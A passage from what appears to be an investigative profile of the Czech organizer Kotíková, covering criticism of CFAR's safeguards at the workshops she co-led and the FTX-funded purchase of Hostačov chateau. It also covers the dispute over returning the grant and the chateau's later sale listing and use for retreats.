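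This was part of the reason a commenter named Gregory urged readers not to go. In 2019 CFAR had published an account of its mistakes over a man involved in its programmes, admitting to a lack of focus on safety and to insufficient safeguards. Gregory saw very little evidence that either had improved. He argued that admitting a failure candidly doesn't restore the right to carry on. In his comparison, a teacher who botches a lesson plan should keep the job, but one who lets an assistant try to abduct a pupil on a field trip should not. He thought CFAR's failures were of the second kind, and that together they showed "gross negligence and utter corporate incompetence".

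Another commenter wrote that CFAR had put teenagers in the care of a man it had reason to distrust, and had not banned him even after he invited a minor to the Burning Man festival. The minor declined. Someone from CFAR agreed that it had made many bad mistakes, but said that several of its staff had stepped in to stop the trip and that CFAR had since stopped running programmes for minors. They added that adults should not expect CFAR to vet its environment especially carefully or reliably.

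One commenter, who had attended about five years earlier and still found the material useful at work, defended CFAR. The commenter thought CFAR had messed up very badly but could still do some good, and that people should tolerate more failure in residential events about psychology than in medicine, but less than in film-making. The commenter advised people to go if they felt fairly strong and could be sceptical about what they were taught. Gregory replied that the benefits were beside the point. He said he wouldn't have bothered to warn anyone if the workshops were merely useless, since people would only lose a few days.

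IrenaK answered him as one of the two leaders. She accepted that it was fair for him to post his warning. She thought CFAR was now quite different from the organization he described, but said she was not the person to prove it, since she was a CFAR developer running a project with other developers and a couple of core staff. She wrote "We see the skulls", meaning that her team was aware of earlier failures, and she believed they could do better because of this. She said they would reduce the risks to participants "to the extent that we reasonably can". She believed in second chances for people and organizations, but left it to the participants to decide whether to trust this team.

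Her reply is courteous, but she asked participants to judge whether to trust the team and gave them little to judge by. The next commenter, who had been asked to recommend possible participants, noticed this and wanted to know which safeguards were in place, such as a code of conduct or a named person to take concerns to. The commenter wrote that agreeing to attend an event with safeguards is very different from agreeing to attend one without. Kotíková does not seem to have answered in the thread. A few sentences about safeguards would have been enough to make her argument about choice much stronger.

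Kotíková's remarks a year later make the gap look more serious. According to notes on her talk, one lesson of the season was that a temporary international community needs explicit norms, from cleaning schedules to policies on how people treat one another, because it has no shared customs to fall back on. Epistea felt it had been "lucky" to avoid major problems and recognized that it had not been fully prepared. She was speaking of the season as a whole, and the workshops may have had better rules of their own, but she led both in the same months, shortly after promising to reduce the risks.

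The workshops went well, as far as the public record shows. Kingsley (2025), in *2022 Czech Workshops*, calls them successful and says that both participants and staff learned a lot. This is CFAR's brief assessment of its own events, written three years later, and it does not discuss safeguards. CFAR had taught one or two workshops a year in the Czech Republic from 2017 to 2020. Kotíková had hoped for more in 2023, but as of September 2025 the four she co-led were still CFAR's most recent main workshops there. CFAR charged a fee for a later series and said that some people should probably not attend, including anyone who does not want to be around people for that many hours.

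## The purchase of Hostačov chateau with FTX money

In the summer of 2022, while her team was preparing Fixed Point in Prague, Kotíková was arranging to buy Hostačov, a chateau in a small village in the Czech Highlands, to use as a venue for workshops and retreats. The money came from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Four months later the exchange went bankrupt, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, eventually went to prison for fraud.

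### The search and the grant

Kotíková had wanted such a place before FTX set up its Future Fund, which supported projects popular with effective altruists. According to Kulveit, she searched for years and investigated dozens of properties. Some were much cheaper but needed years of expensive reconstruction. Hostačov was ready to use and had room for about 60 people. According to CryptoPotato's summary of a Forbes article, the Haša family had turned it into a 17-room hotel in 2007. It came with a restaurant, a pool, tennis courts and an escape room.

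In July 2022 she secured a grant of 107 million Czech crowns, or about $4.5 million. Roughly $3.5 million of it went toward buying the chateau, according to the Forbes article, which the political blog Balloon Juice excerpted. That left about $1 million for running the chateau and other costs. The grant agreement required the recipients to spend all of the money.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's leaders had resigned and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, was still owed two-thirds of a $5 million grant from another foundation that Bankman-Fried funded. Kotíková's project had already received its money and had to decide whether to keep it.

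### Who received the money and who owned the house

The foundation gave the grant to the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), the teenagers' camp organization that Kulveit chaired, rather than to Kotíková or Epistea. ESPR acted as fiscal sponsor. Kulveit said this was because the project fitted ESPR's mission of improving epistemics and because ESPR already had an "equivalency determination", a finding that a foreign organization is the equivalent of an American public charity. American foundations can give much more easily to organizations with this status.

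Most of the grant then went toward buying a company that owned the chateau. Kotíková wrote that she did not own the property but was chief executive of the organization that did, and that that organization was separate from both ESPR and the Czech Association for Effective Altruism. Kulveit added that ESPR took no part in operating the chateau.

Neither of them said who controls the organization that owns the house. This matters because whoever controls it would normally decide whether to sell the house and what to do with the proceeds. A chief executive may have a lot of influence over such decisions, but usually carries them out rather than making them.

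They also gave different dates for the purchase. Kulveit wrote that the transaction was complete and visible in the registry in mid-October, and Forbes also dated it to October. Kotíková wrote that it had "only been finalized this week". Her comment is undated in circulating copies of the thread, but the surrounding discussion places it in about December 2022, some two months later. She may have meant a last legal or financial step after the change of ownership, but she did not explain.

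### How the purchase became public

After FTX's bankruptcy, iRozhlas, the news site of Czech public radio, reported on the grant. According to a Czech summary of its report, Kotíková said she had applied for money for an international education centre and received it on the first attempt. She said she was not afraid that the collapse would affect the chateau, but was ready to return the money if asked.

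An EA Forum member named Bob wrote about the purchase, first in a comment and then in a post titled "ESPR should return the FTX-funded chateau". The forum was already arguing about Wytham Abbey, a manor near Oxford that an effective altruist charity had bought that spring. Bob posted the addresses from the contact pages of ESPR and two Czech groups to show that the purchase did not appear on their websites. He removed the addresses when Kotíková asked him to.

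Kulveit answered at length in a private capacity. He and Kotíková had advised on the Czech Covid measures, and he was worried about who might read the thread because opponents of those measures had noticed the purchase. Some were claiming that the two had known about the fraud at FTX. There is no evidence that they did, and neither Bob nor Forbes accused Kotíková of it.

A Forbes article brought the purchase to a much larger audience in early March 2023. Forbes promoted the article on Twitter by asking why a charitable movement needed "a palatial property with a lake and a frisbee golf course".

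### The case for buying a chateau

Kotíková answered from her experience of running events. She wrote that she had seen how places influence what happens in them, and how good events had not happened because no suitable venue was ready. She wanted an "inspiring and functional space" where people could think, discuss and create. She told Forbes that the chateau was for events of 60 to 100 people and was not intended as an effective altruism project. On the forum, she said it would serve a broader range of organizations trying to improve the world.

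Kulveit was more specific, though he stressed that he was not speaking for the project. He imagined workshops on epistemics for decision-makers, mostly from outside effective altruism. Someone who works on AI regulation, for instance, might learn to think in probability distributions and weigh conflicting statements from different parties. He also thought that researchers who care more about progress than pay might return to a place where they had worked well.

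Hostačov is about an hour and a half from Prague's airport and roughly midway between Berlin and Vienna. Kulveit estimated that people could reach it in under five hours from almost any big European airport. He thought this made it practical for European events of more than three or four days, and for worldwide events of a week or longer.

Kulveit guessed that a venue can easily contribute about 20% to how good an event is. The case for the purchase depends on a number like this. A building can be sold again, so its cost is mainly the interest lost on the money, the upkeep and any loss on resale. At 4% interest, $3.5 million costs $140,000 a year, about as much as all of EAGxPrague 2022. If Hostačov made events 20% better than an ordinary hotel would (a generous reading of Kulveit's guess), it would have to host $700,000 worth of events a year to cover the interest alone. That could be a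 dozen events for 50 people each, with each place worth about $1,170, which is plausible for a busy house. If the true figure is 5%, it would have to host $2.8 million worth of events a year, which is much harder to believe.

A simpler objection is also that organizers could presumably have rented Hostačov for a week at a time, since it was already a hotel that often hosted company meetings. Owning it gave the team control over the calendar and the rooms, and perhaps the kind of lasting reputation that Kulveit had in mind. But a year of rented events would have been a cheap way to find out how much the place itself mattered.

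Kotíková called the project experimental and its theory of change "well thought out" but uncertain. She wrote that if the project did not produce enough value, the owners could sell the property and put the money towards other projects.

### Should they have returned the money?

Bob argued that the money came from a fraud, that effective altruists should not profit from it, and that Kotíková and ESPR should therefore return the money. He also wanted organizations to disclose purchases of this size. He wrote that Kotíková seemed like "a wonderful person" and later insisted that he had never accused anyone of acting illegally.

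For evidence of the fraud, he relied on an interview in which he thought Bankman-Fried had admitted to knowingly mixing customers' funds with the company's. The evidence later became much stronger. Fortune (2024) reported that Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for orchestrating a multibillion-dollar fraud.

It is less certain that this particular grant was stolen money. FTX had pledged 1% of its fee revenue to the foundation, and Bankman-Fried and three colleagues also contributed. Kotíková told Forbes that it had not yet been established exactly where the grant came from or whether it was subject to the bankruptcy. She pointed out that the grant agreement came from FTX Philanthropy Inc., later renamed FTX Foundation, which was not listed among the debtors. This could matter a great deal in court, but it seems to matter less morally, because an exchange that was misusing its customers'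 deposits had no legitimate surplus to give away, whichever account the gift came from.

Kulveit mainly argued that the grantees had acted in good faith. They had checked that the foundation was a legitimate entity, he said, and nobody could expect them to uncover a fraud that professional investors had missed. He added that reliable proof of FTX's insolvency would probably have been worth more on the market than everything the foundation gave away.

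Kotíková and ESPR are not to blame for accepting the money in good faith, but that does not settle whether they should keep it. Bob had not accused them of doing wrong by accepting it, and he replied that his objection rested on what people had learned since the grant. Someone who receives a stolen bicycle as a present has done nothing wrong, but most people would say that they should give it back once they find out.

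Their better argument was that they had no clear legal way to return the money. Kotíková wrote that she knew of no legal mechanism for sending money "back to FTX" so that it would reliably reach the customers who had lost it. Kulveit thought that trying would probably be illegal. He said that under Czech law, a non-profit cannot send a donation given for a specific purpose to a private company in the Bahamas. Both wanted to wait for the courts, which Kotíková expected to take years. In the meantime, she said, she had a responsibility to the staff and the property.

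In late 2022 this was reasonable, because FTX had just collapsed and a hasty payment to the wrong entity might not have helped any customers. But this was an argument for waiting, and she was also preparing to open the house and invite applications for events. Her remark about selling the chateau is also hard to reconcile with her promise to return the money if asked. If the owners had sold it and spent the proceeds on other projects, there might have been nothing left to return. A public promise to hold the proceeds until the bankruptcy court had dealt with the grant would have resolved this conflict with little burden on the project.

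Kotíková said she had always planned to announce the purchase once it was complete and the team had made some adjustments to the house. Kulveit added that lawyers, accountants and technicians had to do checks first, and that announcing an unfinished transaction would have been odd. Bob accepted that they might not want to talk before the purchase, but said they could have disclosed it in October, November or December.

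Whether Kotíková was slow to disclose the purchase depends on when it was completed. If that was only in the week of her comment, she hardly delayed. If Kulveit's date is right, the team said nothing publicly for about two months, and the project's funder collapsed midway through them. A new venue can reasonably wait for its website before it advertises, but after the bankruptcy people had a reason to ask about the money, whether or not the venue was ready. A short statement in November would have spared Kotíková from having to explain herself after journalists had found the purchase.

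### Wytham Abbey and the FTX estate

The dispute over Wytham Abbey ended more clearly. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several of the movement's main organizations, bought the manor in April 2022 for £14.9 million, or $18.6 million, according to ForkLog. This was more than five times the reported price of Hostačov, which Kulveit described as somewhat larger and in better shape. During the bankruptcy proceedings, Effective Ventures settled with FTX's new management and returned the $26.8 million it had received from the FTX Foundation. It also put the abbey up for sale at £15 million, which was less than the £16.2 million it had paid, adjusted for inflation.

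The settlement shows that a lawful way to return FTX money eventually existed, at least for a large charity whose grants were worth pursuing. Kotíková had said she knew of none, but specified that she was speaking about a particular time. There is no public sign that the FTX estate made a claim against ESPR, or that ESPR settled or repaid anything. The estate may have decided that $4.5 million tied up in a Czech building was not worth a lawsuit abroad, or the two sides may have settled privately.

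FTX's customers did far better than people expected in 2022. In May 2024 FTX proposed a plan to pay 98% of its creditors at least 118% of their claims, and in October it won court approval to repay customers in full. Cointelegraph's *Ex-FTX users report funds being released in $900M distribution round* (2026) describes the payment that began in July 2026 as the fifth. The whole Hostačov grant would have increased that payment by half a percent. The case for returning the money is therefore weaker today than when Bob made it, although customers were repaid in dollars rather than in the cryptocurrency they had held, much of which had since risen in price.

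### The chateau since 2023

By November 2024 the chateau was for sale. Sotheby's International Realty's listing, *Historical building for sale, 1800m2, 124673m2 of land*, invited offers without stating a price or naming the seller. It described the house as furnished and in very good condition, with about 12 hectares of land. It gave the energy rating as G, "exceptionally uneconomical", so heating the house for winter workshops must have been expensive.

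Kotíková had said that the owners could sell the chateau if the project did not generate enough value. They may have advertised it for that reason, or because they had run short of money or wanted to settle a claim. There is no public record of a completed sale.

People still use the house for much the same purposes, whoever owns it now. Czech effective altruists announced a weekend retreat there for November 2025, and *AI Entrepreneurs Weekend at Hostačov* offered 25 to 30 founders a mix of hackathon and retreat in March 2026. Hostačov's undated advertisement, *A 60-bed château in Czechia where serious minds tackle important questions*, offers groups the whole building, with 17 bedrooms and six meeting spaces.

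Hostačov's *Programming from July through early September 2026* calls summer 2026 the first full summer of the chateau's "next chapter", which suggests new owners or at least new management. The season was to include weddings and a camp for a Czech youth civic programme as well as retreats and residencies. According to Hostačov's *An open residency*, the managers planned a residency for most of July for people working on AI, governance and related questions, and expected many of them to come from AI safety. Residents could travel to Prague partway through for the Human-Aligned AI Summer School. A residency week with EA Czechia was to follow at the end of the month as part of Hostačov's *Residency · Convening · Festival*.

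This is close to what Kotíková and Kulveit described in 2022, except that effective altruists seem to be more prominent among the guests than either had suggested. The 2026 announcements don't name Kotíková or the owner, so it is unclear whether she is still involved.
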